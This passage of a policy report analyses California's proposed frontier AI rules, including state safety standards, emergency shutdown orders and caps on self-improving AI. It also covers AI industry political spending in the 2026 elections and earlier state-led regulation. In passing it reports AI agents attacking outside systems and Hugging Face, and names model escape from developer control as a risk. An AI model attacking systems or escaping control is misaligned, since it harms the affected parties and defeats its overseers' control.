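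This means the developer, rather than the state, has to go to court first. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge while the model kept running, which could take too long if an agent was attacking a power grid. However, the new power is narrower in scope than SB 1047 because it covers only emergencies. Suppose Northlight releases a model that modestly helps amateurs plan work on a pathogen, and officials see no sign that anyone is about to use it that way. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable. Under the new power, a shutdown order would probably be unavailable, so the state would have to rely on its safety standards to prevent such a release.

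The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. It would let the state cap the development and use of such systems, and would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Charlie Bullock, the critic of the House preemption draft, said the report included a "ban" on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's summary describes a milder measure, under which no cap would apply at first but the state could impose one later. Such a cap would be a state-written limit on how a company does research, which fits level 4, while an order to stop a particular project would be closer to level 5.

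A smaller recommendation would extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom Wiener had dropped from SB 53.

| Proposal | Level | Nearest existing state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards set by the state | 4 | None in force |
| Independent testing at every stage | 3, and 4 where the tests apply a state standard | Illinois audits from 2028, against the company's own framework |
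| Incident reports within 48 hours | 1 | 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027, 15 days in California |
| Emergency shutdown orders, with court review afterwards | 5 | None in force |
| Power to cap AI that designs its successor | 4 or 5, once the state used it | None in force |
| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI research | 1 | None in force |

### The attempt to legislate before January

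Newsom wanted to act on the report before leaving office. On November 23 he said his administration had drafted legislation, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that he trusted the next administration to finish the work, but it would take "five, six months" longer.

Newsom had little time left. Every pending bill died when the legislature's two-year session ended on November 30. New members were due to take their seats on December 7, meet for about two hours and then go home until January 4, the day the next governor was due to take office. Newsom could call a special session, but legislative leaders would have to convene it in early December. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reports that Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thought that unlikely.

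On December 1 Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week, "amplifying" bills that four lawmakers had drafted from the report's recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*). The order, still only a plan in early December, is intended to let agencies start their administrative work before the bills pass. That could save months later, but such an order could not make Northlight meet a standard that no statute has created.

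Newsom did not name the four lawmakers. Two senators have published their own ideas. McNerney proposes setting AI safety standards and requiring safety evaluations, which would carry over the core of the report at levels 3 and 4. He also wrote SB 813, so he has already worked on the verification bodies that a mandate would depend on.

Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to spend a set percentage of their research on safety, report the spending publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Wolffe describes it as a "pacing" bill. If the legislature chose the percentage, the rule would be at level 4 because the company did not write it. But it would regulate spending on safety without setting how safe the result has to be. Northlight could devote the required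 share to safety research, discover that its new model was dangerous and release it anyway. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety work, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how the act defined safety work and who checked it.

Scott Wiener, who steered SB 1047 and SB 53 through the legislature, will not be there to help because he has won a seat in Congress. In a letter published by the California State Senate, he and the main sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws have asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a shared pace of development, with outside verification. They stressed that the agreement wouldn't replace state or federal action. The request suggests that even the legislators with the best record of passing frontier AI laws do not expect new ones soon.

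### Becerra's commitment

Whether any of this becomes law depends heavily on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic governor-elect. In September, his spokesperson promised "firm guardrails around real harms" but did not answer when CalMatters asked whether Becerra would carry out the recommendations Newsom had just ordered, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra's Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, called the kill switch "a gimmick", though he supported a panel to recommend safety policies. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on Becerra's campaign site, promised a process that would include industry's input without being "captured by it", a promise almost any policy could satisfy.

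After the election and the report, Becerra became much more specific. According to Wolffe, he promised early legislation on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The list covers levels 3, 4 and 5. It doesn't include the power to cap self-improving AI, and he called Newsom's report "a starting point" to build on, so he could still drop parts of it.

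The timing makes the pledge somewhat more believable than an ordinary campaign promise. Becerra led Hilton by 22 points in a September poll and won without committing himself to these measures. He made the pledge after winning, when he no longer needed it to get elected and would soon be able to act on it. But general support for a popular report is easy to give, and he has not yet had to choose between a particular clause and a company's objections to it.

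### The initiative that would have bypassed the governor

California voters can also make law directly. A proposed ballot measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). Regulated companies would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities.

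The commission's powers would have combined level 4 with level 5, the top of the scale. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could have certified each company's plan every year, changed or revoked a certification, delayed some expansions of capability and issued emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Its power to delay would have gone beyond the emergencies covered by the November report. The initiative has not become law. When Newsom's agencies published their report, the state still had no authority to order an immediate shutdown.

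A later initiative could still matter because it would not need a governor's signature, the main obstacle so far to level 4 rules in both California and New York. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, pointed to a ballot measure as an alternative if the state government kept delaying, and noted that one had led to California's privacy laws. Even a credible threat of an initiative gives legislators and companies a reason to agree on a bill they can still amend.

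### How the companies have responded

Responding to the November report, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see progress on issues such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group, did not endorse the shutdown power or the state-set standards in that statement.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which it shared with members of Congress before California published its report, gives a better idea of what the company would accept. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and their models. The government could block a model only after the department convinced a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger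 would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic therefore accepts that a government should be able to stop a model, but California's proposal would let officials act before a judge had agreed. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all areas where the California report recommends stronger rules.

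OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In September, after its agents had attacked outside systems, it called for mandatory national safety requirements. Lehane announced the company's support for California's new law on auditors at about the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed it. Because that support came so late, it is weak evidence of how OpenAI will respond to a bill that makes the audits compulsory. In July, Lehane had also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, and a state testing regime would include many such reviews.

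The wider technology industry is likely to be less friendly. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed even SB 53. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That argument is harder to make after the attack on Hugging Face. The trade groups can still argue that nobody knows how to set a good standard, which was Newsom's strongest objection in 2024.

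### Has the limit moved?

An optimist can point out that the main obstacle to level 4 rules has weakened. Newsom's veto rested largely on a lack of evidence, and the incidents supplied some. They also changed what he was willing to ask for, as one would expect if he meant what he wrote in 2024. His successor has endorsed the same core ideas. Bullock predicted that legislatures would be able to pass new rules as the risks became harder to deny, and California's two most recent choices for governor now both support rules that were out of reach in 2025.

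The pessimistic reading is that Newsom asked for strong powers when he was unlikely to have to use them. He made the request with under seven weeks left in office, unveiled the report in Washington and used the occasion to attack Trump. A governor preparing a presidential campaign could gain from this even if the legislature never passed a bill. The fact that he signed only two modest auditor laws in September is weak evidence for this reading. The legislature had passed both bills in the last hours of its session, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*, and a governor cannot add a safety standard to a finished bill.

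Newsom's motives matter less now that Becerra will decide. Even if Newsom proposed the law for selfish reasons, he made it easier for Becerra to adopt it and leaves him a detailed report and draft legislation. The more serious reason for doubt is that sponsors give up strong clauses after introducing a bill, as Wiener did with both SB 1047 and SB 53. The same could happen in 2027, even with a friendly governor.

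Suppose the legislature has an 80 percent chance of passing a frontier safety bill in 2027, and a bill that passes has a 50 percent chance of still containing a standard set by the state. The chance of a level 4 law is then 4 percent if the governor has a 10 percent chance of signing such a bill, and 36 percent if the governor has a 90 percent chance of signing it. With these invented numbers, the governor's support makes a level 4 law much more likely, but still less likely than not, mainly because amendments may remove the standard.

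The incidents have therefore raised p for levels 4 and 5 a good deal, though only for California so far. They have also weakened Leicht's claim that warning shots would change little, but they have not refuted it, because he was writing about laws and California has produced only proposals.

### What would settle it in 2027

The first sign will be how Becerra treats the issue after he takes office on January 4. Micheli expects the legislature to give the new governor some deference if he wants the bills expedited. Calling a special session for them would be strong evidence that he is serious about expediting them. Leaving them to the ordinary session would prove little, since most California laws pass that way.

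The text of the bills will be more informative. A serious level 4 bill would name the body that sets the standard, give it a deadline and forbid companies from releasing models that fail it. If a bill only directs an agency to develop guidance, or verification organizations to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, California will at most have caught up with Illinois. The state's progress on its existing auditor laws also matters, because if it misses the May 1 deadline for publishing the criteria, few verifiers will be ready and opponents will have a good argument for postponing compulsory tests.

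August and September will be the most revealing months, because that is when SB 1047 and SB 53 lost some of their most important provisions in earlier years. A strong bill in June should therefore only slightly raise one's estimate of the chance that California enacts binding rules. If the bill still contains a state-set standard when both houses take their final votes, and Becerra signs it, the claim that California will go no further than disclosure and audits will have been wrong. If legislators remove the standard and Becerra doesn't object, his November pledge will have meant very little.

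The legislature could also enact the shutdown power without the standards. Companies may accept that more readily, because an emergency power hardly affects them on an ordinary day, while a standard applies to every release. California would then have a level 5 law, but Northlight would still decide how safe a model has to be before it goes on sale.

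## Political spending, elections and public opinion

Campaign money could limit what states do by making legislators and governors afraid to go beyond disclosure and audits. The 2026 elections give the first real evidence on whether it does. An AI industry group spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and he lost his race for Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, won his race. The legislators who take up California's safety bills in 2027 will have seen both results.

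### Money raised and money spent

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has to name its donors, but many super PACs have an affiliated nonprofit that can also pay for political ads without naming its own. Such networks tend to announce everything they have raised or expect to receive, so their announced totals are well above those in their Federal Election Commission filings.

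Leading the Future, the largest AI influence network, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. In April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its committees' filings total $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

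Part of the gap between the two totals is probably money that was promised but never paid. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Brockman with $50 million in December 2025. In September 2026 he backed out of a further $25 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Other money may be in the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

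Estimates of the network's spending vary too. White's tracker counts $37.3 million in ads for or against candidates in 50 federal races, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the total at at least $54 million. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

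On the other side, Public First supports candidates who favour stronger regulation. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart lead it. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's nonprofit arm said in June it had raised more than $80 million. After the election, the network said it had spent over $63 million on the midterms. Citation Needed's *Public First* finds only $23.3 million in disclosed candidate ads by late October, in 14 races. Issue ads and gifts to other groups may account for much of the difference.

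Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million in two donations. The company says neither can be used to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). So Anthropic did not directly pay for campaign ads, although its money covers other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns. Its employees also personally gave about $3.2 million to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei.

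By late June, groups that favour regulation had spent more on the 2026 elections than the industry's groups, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). But the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future had more in reserve. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it had about $31 million in July, while Guardrails Alliance, a new group with money from current and former OpenAI employees, had nearly $400,000.

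| Group | Raised or set aside | Spent | Races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million in filings, over $140 million by its own account | $37.3 million in disclosed candidate ads, or at least $54 million in a wider tally | Mostly federal |
| Public First | Over $80 million by its own account | $23.3 million in disclosed candidate ads by late October, over $63 million by its own account | Mostly federal |
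| Meta's committees | $65 million | $1.9 million by late June | State |

### Why so little of it went to state races

When Leading the Future started in August 2025, it said it would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio (Fortune, 2025). The first three are the states that now have frontier AI laws. Yet the network put most of its money into races for Congress. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said it wants AI policy handled at the federal level (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). A friendlier Congress could void state laws, however many pass. In the estimate p × k × v, the network's federal spending mainly affects k, the chance that a state rule survives, while money in statehouse races affects p.

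Meta has concentrated its political spending on the states. Its committees were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates who favour AI, and it joined Google in a separate $10 million committee for California legislative races. But *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker built from federal, Texas and Illinois filings, lists two Meta committees holding $45 million and $20 million as dormant in late June. By then Meta had spent $1.9 million through other committees in Texas and Illinois. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, counted more than $20 million in AI money in state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. The two counts cover different states and dates.

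These sums go further in state legislative races, which cost much less than a Senate campaign. The tracker lists five filings for March 2026 that show a Meta committee spending about $286,000 across four Illinois races. That is roughly $70,000 a race, enough for an outside group to get a legislator's attention. The Illinois House still approved compulsory audits two months later, though Meta may have had other bills in mind.

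Leading the Future has also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, including some in Utah and Michigan, where legislators have proposed frontier AI bills. According to the tracker, it supports such candidates through issue ads, the cost of which it does not have to report.

Governors matter more, since they stopped the level 4 rules in both California and New York. Spending on governors' races followed no clear pattern. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican, become governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. In Tennessee, Public First endorsed Marsha Blackburn for governor with a six-figure ad. As a senator, Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the federal moratorium in 2025.

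Lobbying may influence state laws more than any of this, and for less money. The American Innovators Network spent over $300,000 in New York in 2025, under 4 percent of what Leading the Future later spent against Bores. Hochul had already proposed deleting the release ban from the RAISE Act before most of the group's attack ads ran. Lehane also attributed OpenAI's influence over state laws to conversations with governors' offices, and did not mention elections.

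### The race against Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who wins it. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into not acting on AI safety. Bores warned that the attack would deter other state legislators (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

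The plan seems to be modeled on an earlier campaign by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the industry's super PAC spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other politicians took note. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* argues that Leading the Future wanted to make the same kind of example of Bores.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 percent to 35 percent, with most votes counted. Leading the Future's spending against Bores explains less of this result than it might seem. Groups that favour regulation spent more than $19 million for him, over twice as much. Over $13 million of that came from Public First's Democratic super PAC and $3.3 million from a committee funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto executive who has invested in Anthropic. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting Lasher,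 which was also more than Leading the Future spent.

Lasher had other advantages. He was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a former director of policy for Hochul, and both endorsed him. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 percent the day before the vote. Independent polls showed him nine points behind in April. In May they showed him at most four points behind, and some showed him ahead. These gains suggest that the attacks were not devastating. The attacks may still have lost him some votes, because spending on his behalf was rising at the same time, and nobody can say how he would have done without either.

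Voters also did not get a clear choice about AI safety, because a Manhattan Democrat who disliked the industry could vote for either man. Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act in its first television ad, claiming that it would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and cost jobs, but other ads criticised Bores's past job at the software company Palantir. Lasher promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told both big AI companies that he would not take direction from them.

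The race gives a state legislator considering a safety bill reasons for both caution and confidence. Bores drew $8 million in attack spending over a bill that the governor had already heavily weakened, but he also drew $19 million in support. His platform went well beyond the law he had passed, with independent safety tests for frontier models and plans for a possible kill switch. Public First still backed him, so its donors are evidently willing to defend a politician who wants more than disclosure.

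### Scott Wiener's easier race

Leading the Future did not target Wiener, even though his sponsorship of strict safety bills made him an obvious choice. White's tracker records $8.2 million in spending against Democrats, all of it against Bores. This suggests that sponsoring such bills is not politically dangerous in itself.

Wiener led the June primary for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, and in November he beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor. He led 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports. Its nonprofit also gave $500,000 to a group that attacked Saikat Chakrabarti, who spent nearly $10 million of his own money and lost in the primary.

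The race is weak evidence of whether voters reward AI safety. Wiener has been a prominent local politician for years and is at least as well known for housing and LGBTQ rights as for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) presents his win mainly as a rare defeat for Pelosi, who had endorsed Chan. Israel became a central topic, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. Wiener's victory statement mentions AI in a list with housing, health care and public transport.

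The race does show that a politician can write two frontier safety bills, one of them over the industry's fierce objections, and still move up. Legislators in other states might reasonably discount this, because few have Wiener's standing or an electorate as liberal as his. Manny Rutinel of Colorado, a third case, helped write his state's broad AI law, made that work central to his campaign, and won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. But that law dealt mainly with other uses of AI, so voters weren't judging a rule on catastrophic risk.

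### The November results and the industry's money

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided in the first tallies. Only 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. These figures reflect each group's choice of races more than the effect of its money. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the AI and crypto super PACs won races that were already safe, and that most of what they spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. Leading the Future and Public First both backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, so his win counts for both.

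The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties. Leading the Future explained it by saying that money goes further in primaries, where candidates are less well known. That is also plausible, and a member who owes a first nomination to the network may be grateful for years.

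The network's largest bet on the general election failed. It backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, with about $5 million, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and White's tracker both record the spending, but in different ways. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's earlier defeat had taught others to fear such spending. This time the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

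The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, so these results don't show how voters feel about AI. Republican candidates with AI money lost, but so did many without it. The results do suggest that industry money can't overcome a strong national swing.

### Governors, legislatures and attorneys general

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the party also flipped six governorships, giving it 30 and its first majority since 2011. It took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

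California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their frontier laws, so similar laws should be able to pass in more states if Democrats gain full control of more of them. But full control didn't guarantee stricter rules, since both governors who refused a level 4 rule were Democrats with Democratic legislatures.

None of the five states with new Democratic attorneys general has led on frontier safety. The bills that had advanced outside the three enacting states were in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah. The new attorneys general can apply general fraud and consumer protection laws to AI companies, but they can't enforce frontier statutes their states haven't passed. Texas also elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she, like Brown in Ohio, appealed to voters' unease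 about data centres. That gives her a clearer mandate to act on electricity bills and land use than on biological weapons or runaway models.

The most important result for levels 4 and 5 may be California's election for governor. One Democrat replaced another, so counts of seats that changed party don't include it, but the new governor has promised state standards and a shutdown power.

### What voters want, and how much

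Two-thirds of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. Fifty-six percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice of candidate, so legislators can no longer assume that voters are ignoring the issue.

The second figure is of limited use, partly because it combines AI with data centres and so includes people who mainly object to a large building nearby or to higher power prices. Voters can also call many issues major without changing their vote over any of them. Neither answer shows which government voters want to regulate AI. Someone who thinks AI is harmful may want California to do it, or Congress, or whoever will act first. That person might also be satisfied with better disclosure, so believing that AI does harm does not imply support for a release standard.

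Legislators respond to the prospect of losing votes or donors, and the choices of campaign professionals give a rough idea of how strong that prospect is. By August the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs, and most of them didn't discuss AI. Leading the Future's first ad for a Republican in Texas presented him as a "Trump Conservative" who knows how to win a fight. Strategists with tens of millions of dollars to spend evidently thought other subjects would win more votes, at least for candidates they hoped would be friendly to the industry. Transformer similarly concluded from Bores's loss that AI was not yet a winning issue for Democrats, although opposing the industry might not be disastrous.

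Public First's ads for Donalds are a small sign that state authority can be popular with Republicans, since the group chose that argument to promote him in Florida. Carson makes the much stronger claim that the political risk now lies in ignoring the demand for safeguards, but the organisation he runs raises money by making that claim.

There is some evidence that industry support can also hurt a candidate. Leading the Future had endorsed the California congressman Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him and put $300,000 behind his challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who won. Bores said after the election that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". He is not a neutral observer, and one upset proves little, but legislators now have to consider the risk of accepting industry money as well as the risk of provoking the industry.

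Public opinion in late 2026 still looks much as Leicht expected. People care more about AI, and they are often worried about data centres, jobs and children. He was probably too confident that this concern could not help efforts to pass rules on catastrophic risk. The exit poll came after a series of AI-enabled hacks that made loss of control easier to imagine. A governor who wants a safety standard can now point out that two-thirds of voters are worried about AI in general, but can't yet name a legislator who lost a seat for opposing such a standard.

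### Does money limit what states will do?

There are good reasons to think that political spending limits how far state legislators will go. Spending against one candidate can deter others from introducing bills, and bills that are never introduced don't show up in any record. A member of a state assembly can't count on the $19 million in support that Bores received, especially in a race that the national press ignores. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October and says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

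However, political spending does not appear to have deterred state legislatures. After the first ads against Bores ran, Illinois enacted audit requirements, a committee in Republican Utah approved a frontier bill without dissent, and California passed two laws on AI auditors. Becerra promised to go further after an election in which AI money was widespread. The Utah bill died because of pressure from the White House rather than from a super PAC.

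None of these examples goes beyond level 3 except Becerra's promise, and two of the largest developers supported the Illinois audit bill by the time it passed. No legislature has passed a level 4 rule since Leading the Future was founded. A cap could explain this, but the governors' refusals, federal threats and a shortage of sponsors could explain it equally well. Only two legislatures had ever passed such a rule before, so a gap of little more than a year would not be strange even if the money had no effect.

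The split among the companies weakens the cap but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's donations and its employees' gifts support groups that defend sponsors of safety bills, while OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave money to the network that attacked one such sponsor. OpenAI has since endorsed audits, and some of its employees have paid for ads against politicians whom that network supports. A sponsor can therefore find allies and money inside the industry. But the companies disagree least about the strictest rules. Anthropic has not endorsed a safety standard set by California, and OpenAI has argued that states should leave technical reviews to federal experts. Both might oppose a level 4 bill, and its sponsor would then depend on donors such as Larsen and on employees who disagree with their own company.

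Campaign money probably lowers p only slightly for disclosure and audits. Its effect could be larger for a state-set standard, most likely through private negotiation over amendments in which the other side knows that millions remain unspent. Meta's $20 million California committee was still dormant in June. Members of the California Assembly who vote on a safety bill in late summer 2027 will next face election in 2028, when Leading the Future plans to be spending again.

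## What states did when they led in other fields

The oldest frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet of what happens after the first few states act. States also led on data breaches, consumer privacy, car emissions and chemical safety, and those histories are much longer. Four cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and the sample is biased because fields in which state bills failed leave less of a record. But the cases show which kinds of rule other states copied, whether later laws were stronger or weaker, and when Congress intervened.

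### Breach notification reached every state

In 2002 California enacted the first state law requiring organisations to tell people when an intruder obtains certain personal data about them. It took effect in 2003 and soon became the model for other states, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis (2018). In 2018 South Dakota and Alabama became the last of the fifty states to enact such a law. Dempsey notes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* that the result is in effect a nationwide rule with variations.

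The laws require fairly little. Most cover only data that would help an identity thief. Hawaii's, perhaps the narrowest, applies when a person's name appears with something like a Social Security number or the details needed to access a bank account. A duty to notify also doesn't set a standard for a company's security. The closest equivalent in frontier AI law is the duty to report critical safety incidents, a level 1 rule, although developers report those to state officials, not the people at risk.

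States have generally strengthened their breach laws over time, and Jackson Lewis gives a string of large breaches as one reason. In early 2018 at least 30 states were considering tougher versions, according to Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*, and Oregon and Colorado were considering firm deadlines. JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025) lists further strengthening in New York, California and Oklahoma. A 2018 House draft would have replaced the state rules with a federal one, but Congress has never enacted a general breach-notification law, only laws for particular sectors such as health care.

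### Privacy laws spread in a weaker form

California's consumer privacy law of June 2018 began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill. Eighteen more states had enacted broad privacy laws by June 2024. No state joined them in 2025, but Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont did in 2026. That makes 23 states. Privacy World's *Adding to the Count* (2026) puts the total at 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law mostly applies to companies with over $1 billion in revenue.

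Hardly any of these states copied California. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) found that all 18 of the other laws enacted by 2024 follow a Washington State bill. That bill never passed in Washington, largely because legislators disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia enacted a version in 2021. Amazon had drafted the language behind Virginia's law and Microsoft had contributed to it, according to Protocol's reporting, as cited by The Markup. The Markup also found that 14 of 20 state privacy bills pending in 2021 used the same framework or were weaker.

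Lobbying is part of the explanation. The Markup's *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (2022) drew on interviews with legislators and on testimony and lobbying records from 31 states. It found that companies had supplied draft language that led to industry-friendly bills in Utah, Virginia, Washington and Minnesota. In 2020, Connecticut's Senate majority leader proposed letting people sue, but the law the state eventually enacted leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Francis adds that California kept changing its law through amendments, regulations and a second ballot initiative in 2020, so other states had no stable text to copy.

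EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *State of Privacy 2025* graded the first 19 state privacy laws. California got a B+, no state got an A, and nine states failed, including Virginia with 11 points and Iowa with 4. Both advocacy groups want individuals to be able to sue, so they mark down laws that don't allow it. But the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in *State Consumer Privacy Laws Are Being Corrupted by Lobbying*, would also give most of these laws Ds or Fs.

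Lehane said he had this precedent in mind for OpenAI's work in the states, and it is discouraging for anyone hoping for strict rules. The later history is more encouraging, because it shows that states can start from a weak template and improve it. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health records. New Jersey added a similar ban to its own law in June 2026, and Connecticut ordered an easier way for people to have data brokers delete their information, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up* (2026).

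The newest state privacy laws differ in strictness. Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* explains that where those two states' laws depart from earlier ones, they generally require less of companies. Vermont's law covers smaller businesses and limits data collection more tightly. But Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that none of the four new laws lets individuals sue, and that all of them give companies at least 30 days to fix a violation before the state can act, though two states will later end that grace period.

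Congress has not enacted a general privacy law either. House Republicans have proposed one, the SECURE Data Act, which would override much of state privacy law, according to the National Law Review. A House panel took testimony on the bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026).

### California's car standards lasted for decades

California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did. When Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars in 1967, it made an exception for California, which can ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Other states can't get waivers, but Congress has let them adopt California's standards since 1977, and more than a dozen have adopted at least some of them.

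These are level 4 rules because a state agency, the California Air Resources Board, decides how much pollution is acceptable and carmakers must comply. The board tightened the standards over the years. Its latest rule for passenger cars would have ended sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035 in California and the states that followed it, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025).

In spring 2025 Congress voided the waivers for that rule and for two rules on heavier vehicles. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority. The EPA had consistently held, even during Trump's first term, that its waiver decisions were not rules and that the act didn't apply to them, as Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) points out. Trump signed the resolutions in June, and eleven states, including California, sued the same day. In September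 the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, and in December the judge was still deciding who could take part, according to the docket summary in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards (California v. United States, N.D. Cal., 3:25-cv-04966)*.

The case shows that Congress can undo strict state standards even after other states have relied on them for decades. But the danger to AI laws is probably smaller. California's car rules needed a federal waiver, so Congress had a recent federal decision to cancel. State AI laws don't need a waiver, and to override them Congress would normally have to get a bill past a Senate filibuster, unless it used the budget process. Members of Congress had already tried to change or revoke California's waiver power through ordinary bills. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*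 lists such bills in three successive Congresses, none of which became law.

### State chemical laws came before federal reform

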